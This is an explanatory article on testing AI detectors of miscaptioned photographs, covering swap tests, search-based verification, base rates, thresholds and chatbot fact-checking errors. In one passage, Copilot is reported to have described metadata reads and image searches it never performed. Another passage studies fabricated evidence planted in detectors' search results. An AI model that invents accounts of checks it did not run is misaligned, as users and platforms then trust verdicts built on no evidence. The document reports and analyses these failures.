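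The paper also gives two F1 scores for the verdicts, 0.9679 in the text and 96.54 (0.9654) in its comparison with HAMMER. The lower score matches the one from the previous pass through the training data, so the comparison probably mixes results from two versions of the detector. The difference is too small to matter, but both scores come from the validation set, which the researchers also used to choose the final version, and all the pictures are synthetic, so neither score measures how well MiD-VLM would recognize a genuine flood photograph with the wrong city in its caption.

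### When a shortcut is still useful

A platform may not care why a detector is right, as long as it stays right on the posts it will receive. If false posts have captions that fit their pictures poorly, low similarity between the two is a useful warning sign that takes little compute to measure. MUSE caught 70.8% of VERITE's out-of-context pairs after training only on NewsCLIPpings, so the cue also worked on a new collection.

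Those pairs were also artificial, however, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found the wrong photographs themselves by searching for keywords from the true captions. MUSE caught only 12.4% of the miscaptioned pairs, which are closer to real posts because their false captions come from claims that fact-checkers had investigated.

Generator traces help identify generated images, which some platforms may want to label anyway. They can't help with the old flood photograph, and they would cast suspicion on a harmless generated illustration. In Chrysidis and colleagues' collection of corrected posts, AI-generated pictures were also much less common than authentic pictures in misleading contexts.

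Even a test on an unfamiliar source can make a shortcut look more reliable than it is. Khatiwada trained the punctuation classifier without captions from one publisher, then tested it on that publisher's captions. It scored 98.8 on one held-out publisher and 96.3 on another. But most of the captions from both came from fact-checking articles, which probably quote claims in similar ways. On social media, many people leave the full stop off true captions, and anyone posting a false caption can add one.

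## When the pair alone cannot settle the question

A detector that used no shortcuts would still fail on some pairs, such as the two look-alike streets. Swapping a caption can also produce such a pair. If nothing in the old flood photograph identifies the city, replacing the first city's name with the second's makes an accurate caption false, but nothing in the picture contradicts it.

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a caption is false, once the judge has seen the photograph, are

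log-odds(false | photograph) = log-odds(false) + ln [P(photograph | false) / P(photograph | true)]

The first term on the right measures how likely such a caption is to be false before anyone looks at the picture. The second measures the evidence the picture adds. If the scene is as likely to come from one city as from the other, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, whichever city the caption names. If captions naming the two cities are also false about equally often, a perfect reasoner gives both pairs the same log-odds and therefore the same verdict, which must be wrong for one of them.

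An unchanged verdict is therefore excusable here, but 95% confidence in both verdicts is not, if half the captions in the test are false.

Undecidable pairs also limit the accuracy a detector can reach by comparing the image with the caption. If a share u of the test pairs is undecidable and half of those pairs mislead, the best expected accuracy is 1 − u/2, or 85% when three pairs in ten are undecidable. A detector that does much better must be using something else, such as a web search, a memory of the photographs or a shortcut in the captions.

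### Clues in the photograph

Most photographs contain some clues to their origin. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes how researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center tested seven chatbots on ten published news photographs. One showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, in October 2024. Perplexity picked out a Spanish-style number plate, southern European stucco and the muddy brown water, searched the web with those clues, and correctly named the place, date and photographer. Grok used much the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt with the words "Venice Beach" on it, and concluded that the flood was in Venice, Italy.

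Such clues are better at ruling a caption out than at confirming it. A Spanish number plate is strong evidence against a caption that names a city in Ohio, but it can't distinguish between two towns in the same Spanish province. Winter coats are evidence against a July date, but they can't show whether a caption that says January has the right year. A tester can therefore write several false captions for one photograph, naming cities on another continent, in a neighboring country and in the next valley. If the verdict changes for the distant cities but not for the nearby one, the detector is probably using the evidence in the picture about as well as possible.

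Models can be good at working out where a photograph was taken from details in it. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center's test read blurred signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest and used them to find the exact location. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 models on locating 25 travel photographs. A few ChatGPT models slightly outperformed Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, and the others did worse than Lens.

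Memory of famous pictures and people is less dependable. Most of the chatbots identified the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but misidentified the pope as one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and so got the date wrong too. Memorizing photographs with their original captions would help a model on a test built from news archives, but not with an unpublished snapshot.

Only 14 of the Tow Center's 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. The chatbots got the place right most often, then the date, then the photographer. Their errors on dates matter for the flood pair, because an old photograph of the right city can mislead through its date alone. GPT-5, the best of the seven, got all three right in just over a quarter of its answers. Newer models probably do better, but skill at reading clues doesn't help when the photograph contains none.

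### Looking up the photograph's history

The alternative is to look for evidence outside the pair. For the flood photograph, a fact-checker might proceed like this:

1. Search for earlier copies of the image itself.
2. Use the pages that carry those copies to establish the photograph's date, place and source.
3. Check separately whether the second city flooded this morning.
4. Compare the caption with the photograph's history.

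Checking only whether the city flooded would give the wrong answer, because it did. The lie is in the pairing.

An image search can show that a photograph is old, but not that it is new. If a news site published the photograph in 2019, a fact-checker can reject a caption that says it was taken this morning, even without knowing which city it shows. If the search finds nothing, the photograph may be new, or the search engine may not have indexed the older copy. GPT-5 wrongly called a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza AI-generated, on the grounds that a search had found no copy from a reputable outlet.

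The search also has to use the image itself. The chatbots mostly described a photograph in words and searched for that description, which could fit many other photographs. One of them, o4-mini-high, mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine because both had partly collapsed ceilings.

COVE, Tonglet and colleagues' system, follows most of this procedure. It collects captions from web pages that carry the image, matches the image to Wikipedia entries, and has a VLM describe what is visible. Llama 3, a language model, then fills in a record of the image's source, date, location, motivation, people, things and event, writing "Unknown" where the evidence is missing. Llama 3 compares the caption with the record only after filling it in.

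Writing the record first makes the verdicts much more accurate. On 1,500 validation pairs from NewsCLIPpings, COVE was right 88.3% of the time. When Llama 3 received the raw evidence instead of the record, accuracy fell to 78.2%, and the share of false captions it caught fell from 89.8% to 60.7%.

Finding the facts about an image is much harder than checking a caption against them. On 5Pils-OOC, a set of images that fact-checkers had investigated, COVE scored 58.2% with the record it had compiled and 95.9% with the true one. GPT-4 had written the accurate captions from the same true facts, which made those captions easy to recognize, but with the true record COVE also caught 92.1% of the false captions. In a sample of COVE's mistakes on this set, Tonglet and colleagues attributed 57.1% to wrong entries in the record, 36.9% to missing entries and 1.2% to faulty reasoning from a good record.

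SNIFFER, an earlier system from 2024, has a simpler design. A fine-tuned VLM checks the caption for conflicts with the image, and a language model checks it for conflicts with text found by searching with the image. In Tonglet and colleagues' tests on 5Pils-OOC, SNIFFER scored 56.3% and COVE 58.2%, so neither was much better than guessing. SNIFFER accepted most captions, recognizing 86.4% of the accurate ones but only 26.1% of the false ones. COVE rejected most of them, and recognized 33.0% of the accurate captions and 83.3% of the false ones.

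A good record also helps people judge the next false caption for the same image. Tonglet and colleagues took 30 images whose false captions the systems had already detected and swapped in three new captions for each. Two groups of three students judged the new captions, first unaided and then with help. SNIFFER's explanations of the old error raised one group's accuracy from 38.9% to 60.0%, and COVE's records raised the other's from 34.4% to 85.6%. A record that includes the date helps with a caption that gets the year wrong, while an explanation of why "Indonesia" was wrong is little help. The study was small, and it used only images from successful detections, which probably favored good records.

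### What each step adds

Several papers from 2025 report their systems' accuracy with and without particular steps. Two of them used 1,000 image-caption pairs from a verification challenge at the ACM Multimedia conference.

In *RAMA* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a small language model turns the caption into web searches, reads the results and writes a summary. Three VLM judges then vote based on the image, caption and summary. *Fact-Checking at Scale* (Phan, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2025) describes SearchOOC, which looks for web pages that carry both the image and the caption and asks the VLM o4-mini only if the search is inconclusive. In *E-FreeM²*, Phan, Pham and colleagues (2025) search with both the caption and the image, keep only results from reputable sites, and rank them by how closely their pictures match. They tested this method on NewsCLIPpings.

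| System | Step | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMA, best Qwen judge | Caption search | 83.3 | 89.1 |
| RAMA, InternVL judge | Caption search | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| SearchOOC | Image and caption search | 86.2 | 96.0 |
| E-FreeM² | Image evidence | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| E-FreeM² | Text evidence | 77.1 | 90.0 |
| E-FreeM² | Filter for reputable sites | 56.5 | 90.0 |

RAMA's vote brought its accuracy to 91.0%, only ten pairs more than the InternVL judge managed alone.

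Search helped every system, but these gains may not carry over to a new flood photograph. RAMA never searches for the image. Its approach works for one of its examples, a post announcing that the actor Will Smith and his son had died in a car crash, because fact-checkers had already exposed the hoax. For the flood pair, the same search would find many reports that the second city flooded this morning, and the judges might become more confident in a false pairing.

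SearchOOC first checks whether any website already calls the pair out of context. This is sensible in practice, but part of the 96.0% may come from finding other people's fact-checks, which a post from this morning wouldn't have yet. The next check is riskier because SearchOOC accepts the pair if it finds a close enough match for either the image or the caption on any page. Under that rule as written, the 2019 news story that proves the flood photograph is old would count as evidence that the new caption is accurate.

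The challenge's main task was to write full verification reports on real cases, and the same team came second of four. The paper describes the team's score of 644.65 as a clear lead, but its table gives another team 844.22. To date a photograph, the team's system combines a text search with a reverse image search, then ranks all the results by how well their wording matches the title, place and description supplied with the case. If the supplied place is wrong, this ranking could push the page with the true origin down the list. To save on search fees, the system stops at the first confident match.

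In E-FreeM², the filter for reputable sites mattered more than either kind of evidence. But every photograph in NewsCLIPpings comes from one of four large news organizations, so the filter tends to keep the pages with the original captions. For a resident's snapshot of the flood, the filter might discard the only page that shows where the picture came from.

Overfitting can also be a problem. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier system, trained on synthetic data, that scored 93.0% on the public challenge pairs but 65.5% on a private set from 2024.

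### When search results mislead

In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when generative AI makes news more varied. They expanded 4,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs to 16,000 by having GPT-4o reword or falsify captions and an image generator produce variations of the photographs. They then tested six detectors, including SNIFFER, and gave them web evidence for each pair. The detectors' F1 fell by 14.8% on average.

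That figure is a fall in percentage points, measured on pairs in which only the picture changed. GPT-4o-mini recognized 75.6% of real news items with their original photographs and 35.7% with AI variations of those photographs. None of the six detectors fell by more than 5.5 points when the captions of real items were reworded instead.

Some of these errors are debatable. Li and colleagues count a real caption paired with an AI variation of its photograph as real news, and human checkers agreed that the variations kept the original meaning. But a generated picture can mislead readers, so flagging one is partly justified. An AI variation also has no publication history, so a reverse image search can't find the page that would have helped verify the original.

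A match between caption and image is not evidence that the pair is true if the same person controls both. When GPT-4o wrote a false story and the image generator illustrated it, the picture agreed with the caption. SNIFFER apparently detected only 17.9% of these fully fabricated items, compared with 76.2% of ordinary mismatched pairs. The table's labels are inconsistent, but only one class of fake items changes both image and text.

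The researchers also planted fabricated evidence among the search results, some of it supporting the claim and some contradicting it. These are the accuracies on the pairs with varied images:

| Detector | Original photographs | Varied images | Varied images and planted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.3 | 72.4 | 66.7 |
| CMIE | 90.9 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| SNIFFER | 84.3 | 73.5 | 70.3 |
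| GPT-4o-mini | 83.3 | 64.4 | 44.6 |
| LEMMA | 79.6 | 68.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 73.7 | 63.7 | 37.2 |

Planted evidence lowered accuracy by another 14.6 points on average, about as much as the varied images had. Three detectors ended up below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. (The last column comes from the paper's appendix, because the comparison in the main text repeats the figures for varied images without planted evidence.) Li and colleagues suggest that specialized detectors lose less accuracy because they filter their evidence. This fits CMIE and SNIFFER but not LEMMA, which lost the most of any detector.

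Search can go wrong even when nobody has planted false evidence. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* reports that the British fact-checkers at Full Fact found Google's AI tools repeating false claims about miscaptioned footage that Full Fact had already debunked. Very recent events cause a different problem. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when *Wired* asked several AI platforms about the capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, some gave wildly inaccurate answers, and one response began "That didn't happen". A detector with the same weakness could reject an accurate caption about an event that happened hours earlier.

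### "Cannot tell" as a third verdict

If neither the pair nor the search settles the question, the right verdict is "cannot tell". Some systems allow this answer but then convert it to another label. COVE's Llama 3 can answer "Unknown", which the researchers then replace with whichever label it predicts most often. One of RAMA's three judges can answer "unknown", which counts as a vote for "false". Yang and colleagues suggest sending a case to a person if "unknown" wins the majority, but that can't happen when only one judge can give that answer.

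Newer work treats insufficient evidence as a valid verdict. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) requires systems to choose between "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting/cherry-picking", and supplies the claim's date and place. Separating the last two verdicts helps someone checking the claim decide whether to search further or weigh contradictory sources. One entry, *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), combines text search with reverse image search and has a VLM rate its agreement with each of the four verdicts separately. A tester could use those ratings to see whether a swap moves a detector toward "refuted" or only toward "not enough evidence". In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026), one model first assesses how the visual evidence bears on the claim, and a second model uses that assessment to choose between "supported",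 "refuted" and "not enough information".

Offering the option doesn't guarantee that a model will take it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, tested 18 VLMs on questions that the image can't answer. They call these questions "out-of-context", which has nothing to do with miscaptioned photographs. One of their five categories, missing knowledge and background, covers questions about an identity, place, time or event that neither the image nor general knowledge reveals. "When did this flood happen?" would belong there. These are the percentages of such questions that the models correctly declined to answer:

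| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 74 | 56 | 78 |
| o1 | 72 | 40 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 30 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 20 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 0 | 44 |
| Average of all 18 | 36 | 24 | 41 |

Most models answered most of these questions anyway. The format mattered a great deal for some models, so testers who ask whether a pair misleads and accept only "yes" or "no" have reason to be cautious. The individual figures are rough, though, because each cell seems to cover only about 50 questions, as nearly all the figures are multiples of 2%.

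A high refusal rate can also reflect general caution. Gemma 4 26B refused 92% of questions when Zhu and colleagues withheld the image. Refusing is reasonable when there is no picture, but the researchers warn that some questions may sound unanswerable from their wording alone. When they told Qwen3-VL-8B to decline unanswerable questions, it did so more often but did worse on questions it could have answered. Asking it to reason step by step gave a better balance between the two.

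A tester can run a misinformation detector twice on an image with two captions that name different cities, when the image doesn't show which city is correct. Without search, the detector should answer "cannot tell" for both captions. With a search that finds the old news story, it should answer "not misleading" for the caption with the true city and "misleading" for the one with the false city. A detector that always answers "cannot tell" would pass only the run without search.

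## Deciding whether a detector is fit for use

Swap tests sort detectors into four broad profiles, each of which leads to different errors in use. The invented flip rates below illustrate each profile. In these examples, every caption swap and image swap should change the verdict, no control swap should, and the photographs contain the evidence needed to decide.

| Profile | Caption swaps | Image swaps | Control swaps |
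|---|---|---|---|
| Moves when it should, stays when it should | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| Moves at any change | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Follows only the caption | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| Hardly moves | 4% | 3% | 2% |

### Errors and remedies

A detector whose verdict changes when a swap should change it, and otherwise stays the same, is ready for a trial on real posts, but it will still make mistakes. It can't judge a photograph that gives no sign of where or when it was taken, so those cases need a search for earlier copies. It may also flag harmless illustrations, such as the one used with the insurance column, so the trial should include plenty of them.

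If a detector's verdict flips after any change to the input, it depends on incidental details. CJR reports that chatbots in the Tow Center's test sometimes called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph real, or the reverse. Two people who posted the same pair on a platform could then get opposite labels. Converting all images to one format, fixing the prompt and averaging several runs may help. If the control flip rate stays high after that, the tester should reject the detector.

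A detector that relies only on the caption will pass the old flood photograph whenever its caption sounds ordinary, and will flag accurate posts whose captions sound like false ones. The tester should first check that the image reaches the model. If it does, training on crossed pairs may help, because neither the caption nor the image alone predicts the label. If the detector still ignores the image, it may be useful for spotting known false claims in text, as long as nobody presents it as a check on images.

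A detector whose verdicts hardly change when the caption or image is swapped gives nearly every post the same verdict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which called nothing in DeceptionDecoded misleading, is an extreme case. The remedy depends on whether the scores behind the verdicts change. MLCCD's scores rose sharply on average for false captions, although most of its verdicts stayed "real", so a lower threshold would probably catch more false captions. If the scores hardly change either, no threshold will help, and the tester needs a different model or more evidence.

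### What happens to 1,000 posts

Even a detector with the best profile can produce mostly false alerts when misleading posts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 posts are misleading. The table applies to these posts two pairs of rates that Wu and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeceptionDecoded, one for subtle image changes and one for significant caption changes.

| | Subtle image changes | Significant caption changes |
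|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts caught | 53.3% | 93.0% |
| False alarms on harmless posts | 19.7% | 7.8% |
| True alerts, out of 50 misleading posts | 27 | 47 |
| False alerts, out of 950 harmless posts | 187 | 74 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 39% |

One alert in eight is right with the lower rates. With the higher rates, the detector misses only three or four misleading posts, but most of its alerts are still wrong.

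The calculation is easier to see in odds:

odds that an alert is right = odds that a post misleads × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The odds that a post misleads are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The detection rate for significant caption changes is about 12 times the false-alarm rate, so the odds that a flagged post is misleading are about 12 to 19. For half the alerts to be right, the detection rate would have to be 19 times the false-alarm rate. A detector that catches 93% of misleading posts could then flag at most 4.9% of harmless ones.

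Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. A program that labeled every post "not misleading" would be right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for a detector with the better set of rates and 79% for one with the worse set.

The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has counted misleading pairs among ordinary posts. If only 1% of posts are misleading, the share of correct alerts falls to 11% with the higher rates and 3% with the lower ones. The rates are also probably optimistic, because Gemini had a trustworthy article about each event. A post about this morning's flood comes with no such article, and GPT-4o caught far fewer false captions without one. Wu and colleagues didn't test harmless items without the article, so the false-alarm rate for that case is unknown.

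### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold for an alert reduces false alarms and misses more misleading posts. When misleading posts are rare, the trade can be worth making. The hints that Wu and colleagues added to their prompts had roughly the effect of moving a threshold. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, converted to 1,000 posts of which 50 mislead:

| Hint in the prompt | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
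|---|---|---|---|
| Probably distorted | 42 | 258 | 14% |
| None | 37 | 130 | 22% |
| Reputable source | 22 | 2 | 92% |

The detector in the last row misses more than half of the misleading posts, and its otherwise excellent result is fragile. The false-alarm rate of 0.2% comes from only about eight of the 4,000 harmless items. If that rate rose to 2% on real posts, just over half the alerts would be right. A hint is also a poor way to set a threshold, because most posts don't come from reputable sources and the same hint made Qwen2.5-VL-32B pass nearly everything. A cutoff on the model's answer probabilities gives the tester finer control.

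The best cutoff depends on what the platform does with an alert. Let p be the probability that a post misleads. Acting on the post risks harming an innocent poster, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. Acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

A detector can need a different cutoff for each action. If removing an accurate post is nine times as bad as leaving a misleading one up, the cutoff for removal is a 0.9 probability that the post is misleading. Sending an accurate post to a human checker does much less harm. If it is a ninth as bad as missing a misleading post, the cutoff for sending posts to a checker is 0.1.

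This rule requires a calibrated probability, and a detector calibrated on a test set may be badly miscalibrated in use. In a test set where half the pairs are misleading, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a pair is misleading. If only 5% of real posts are misleading, and both kinds of post otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds fall by a factor of 19. The true probability is then about 32%, too low to justify removal under this rule.

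### Why stated confidence should not decide removal

Stated confidence is a poor substitute for such a score. Kheddache and Lalonde found that GPT-4o gave most of its correct "fake" verdicts with only medium confidence. A rule that removed posts only at high confidence would let most of those fakes through. A platform also couldn't fine-tune the rule, because there are only three confidence levels.

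A model can also give a highly confident answer based on checks it never ran. The Tow Center gave Microsoft's Copilot a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar. According to CJR, Copilot's answer described reading the file's metadata, which didn't exist, and searching three image-search services. The answer credited the picture to a John Smith and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Before removing a post, a platform should therefore require evidence that someone can open and check, such as a page that published the photograph in 2019.

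### Sending unstable verdicts to people

Asking the model to decline difficult cases isn't enough. GPT-4o judged every one of Kheddache and Lalonde's GossipCop items and declined only 4% of their AMMeBa items, although its verdicts on more than a tenth of each set changed between runs.

A platform can run each post through the detector three times and send it to a person if the verdicts differ. At GPT-4o's rate on GossipCop, a person would review about 120 of every 1,000 posts. Some posts with unstable verdicts would still get through, because a post with an even chance of either verdict gets the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. With five runs, this falls to about 6%.

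Running a detector again on the same image-caption pair can't catch an error it makes every time, and a detector that follows only the caption may make such errors. Asking a second model can also fail, as AFP's journalists found with a photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a severely malnourished nine-year-old in Gaza City. Orsini and Mahieddine (2025) report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that Grok, the chatbot on X, said the picture was taken in Yemen in 2018. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed it in Yemen.

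For posts that could do serious harm, a platform might therefore have a person review every alert, not only the unstable ones. It could also run a control swap on each post, such as a light paraphrase of the caption, and treat a changed verdict as another reason for review.

### Testing again after an update

A new version of a model can make different kinds of errors, so a threshold chosen for the old version may no longer suit it. On subtle caption changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught somewhat fewer misleading items than Gemini 1.5 Pro but raised only about a third as many false alarms. In the example with 1,000 posts, switching to the newer version would remove about 135 false alerts but miss about four more misleading posts. Most platforms would welcome that, but one with enough checkers to review every alert might prefer the older version.

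The tester should rerun the same swapped pairs after every update and compare the verdicts pair by pair. Small changes are hard to detect because, if the true flip rate is 10%, the measured rate will typically vary by about two percentage points from one sample of 200 control pairs to another. The tester should also add new pairs each time, in case the old ones have entered the training data.

A detector also needs another test after a change to its prompt or search engine, and may need one simply because time has passed. Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake about Mariam Dawwas, but repeated it to other users the next day.

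### Chatbots as photo checkers

Many people already use general chatbots as detectors. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts on X from the first days of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers. One AI-generated video appeared to show a bombed airport. Euronews (2025) reports that, within minutes, Grok described it as real damage from an attack in Tel Aviv and from a different attack in Tehran.

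A detector's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes a video that Grok identified as Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English and as footage linked to Gaza when asked in Arabic. Both answers were wrong. Translating the question should be a control swap, so a detector meant for several languages needs testing in each of them.

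Some of the most damaging errors have been false alarms on accurate pairs. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of a girl begging for food in Gaza City on 26 July 2025. Grok told X users that it showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014, and many of them repeated this to dismiss the picture as misinformation. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) traced the photograph to the agency with a reverse image search. After Grok's answer about Mariam Dawwas, people accused the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron of spreading disinformation for posting a genuine, recent photograph. In both cases Grok presented a new photograph as an old one from another country, which is the reverse of the flood example.

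Fact-checkers at Full Fact ran a more systematic trial in 2026. They asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models a neutrally worded question about each claim just before publishing their fact check, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, six of them after publication. Three models misidentified a video of a Russian gas explosion as a fire in Belfast. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, labelling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated both before and after publication. Full Fact reports the number of errors but not the number of questions, so the error rate is unknown.

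Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the models could find published fact checks. Full Fact's own results show how much these can help, since every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a Ryanair window was right after the fact check was published.

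OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. If a model couldn't open the picture, it had only text to work from, so its mistake is weak evidence of how it judges images. Anyone choosing a detector should test it through the same channel and with the same kind of input they will use in practice.

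Single cases are a poor guide to which model to choose. In September 2026, Grok repeatedly labelled an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot returned a verdict of insufficient evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). Ten months earlier, Gemini and Copilot had both accepted a fake protest picture as genuine. AFP found that Gemini had generated the picture (RNZ, 2025).

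### AI-written notes on X

X uses AI more cautiously in Community Notes. Since September 2025, bots have been able to draft notes, but a note appears under a post only if human raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in the seven months up to March 2026.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
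|---|---|---|
| Displayed, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated helpful, out of notes that received a final rating | 88.8% | 68.5% |

The 88.8% doesn't measure detection accuracy, because only about a fifth of the AI notes received a final rating and a note rated "helpful" isn't always true. The bots also choose which posts to write about from a list of eligible posts that X gives them. If those posts are misleading more often than the average post, the odds that a listed post is misleading are much higher than 1 to 19. An earlier analysis in Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that raters judged AI notes helpful about as often as human ones.

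When raters rejected an AI note, their most common reason was that the post didn't need one. They gave this reason in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one example, a bot wrote a note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was only a joke. X's interface lets AI writers submit notes only on posts they classify as misleading, which may encourage such errors. R Street estimates that raters spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

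A model's mistake can spread even if human raters never approve it. In October 2025, a bot drafted a note saying that MSNBC's video of a protest in Boston was from 2017, when the video was new. Raters never approved the note, but some X users could see the draft, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post, and the bot eventually corrected itself. A platform that wants people to check a model's verdicts should keep those verdicts out of public view until the checks are done.

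### Automatic labels, or ranking and explaining

The best argument for automatic labels is speed. AI notes that got a rating took a median of six hours to get it, and most notes never got one. The researcher Martin Saveski, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, says that the sooner a note appears, the more likely it is to reduce further engagement with the post. People also can't review every post on a large platform, so without automatic labels many misleading posts will stay unlabeled.

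But a platform that labels posts automatically makes a public accusation with every false alert. At the lower rates in the worked example, it would wrongly label 187 posts while catching 27 misleading ones. Even a correct technical signal can lead to a wrong label. A family photograph of the US congressman Ro Khanna carried an AI watermark only because someone had used a digital tool to obscure parts of it for privacy (Lead Stories, *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring*, 2026). It would have been correct to label the photograph "edited with AI" but not "fake".

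A weak detector is better used to rank posts for checkers to review. Checkers who picked 214 of the 1,000 posts at random would find about 11 misleading ones. If they reviewed the detector's 214 alerts instead, they would find 27. They would spend time on the other 187 posts, but nobody would be falsely accused. Ranking also works without calibrated confidence, as long as misleading posts tend to score higher than harmless ones.

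R Street recommends a similar approach for Community Notes, showing raters the notes from the most successful writers first. It estimates that rating 7,040 neglected AI notes would add about 6,193 helpful notes to the 5,673 already rated helpful. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the rated ones. That may be too generous, since raters might respond more readily to clear cases.

A detector used for explanation gives the checker evidence to judge. Sud and Bregler (2025), in *Exploring the context of online images with Backstory*, describe an experimental Google tool that reports when and where an image has appeared online, whether someone has altered it and whether AI generated it. They point out that knowing whether AI generated an image usually doesn't settle whether to trust it. Fact-checkers are using Backstory in a limited release, according to Indicator's *New web search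 tools to cut through the slop*. Phan and colleagues' verification system writes fact-checkers reports that link to its sources and list what remains unknown.

Checkers should probably see the photograph's history before the model's verdict. Otherwise they may simply approve the verdict, as Borenstein and colleagues' annotators may have done with their model's labels.

For now, the case for ranking and explaining is stronger than the case for automatic labels when the judgment is whether a pair misleads. People on X have approved large numbers of AI-drafted notes, but there is no comparable record of the same drafts appearing without approval. Automatic labels are easier to defend when they state a narrow fact that the platform has confirmed, such as "This photograph appeared online in 2019". That label would warn readers about the old flood photograph and would still be true when the same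 photograph appears above the insurance column.

Ranking still doesn't show checkers the misleading posts that the detector misses. In the weaker example, 23 of the 786 posts that raised no alert are misleading. If checkers reviewed a random 200 of those 786, they would expect to find about six misleading posts, enough to roughly estimate what the detector misses and to add a few new pairs to the swap tests.
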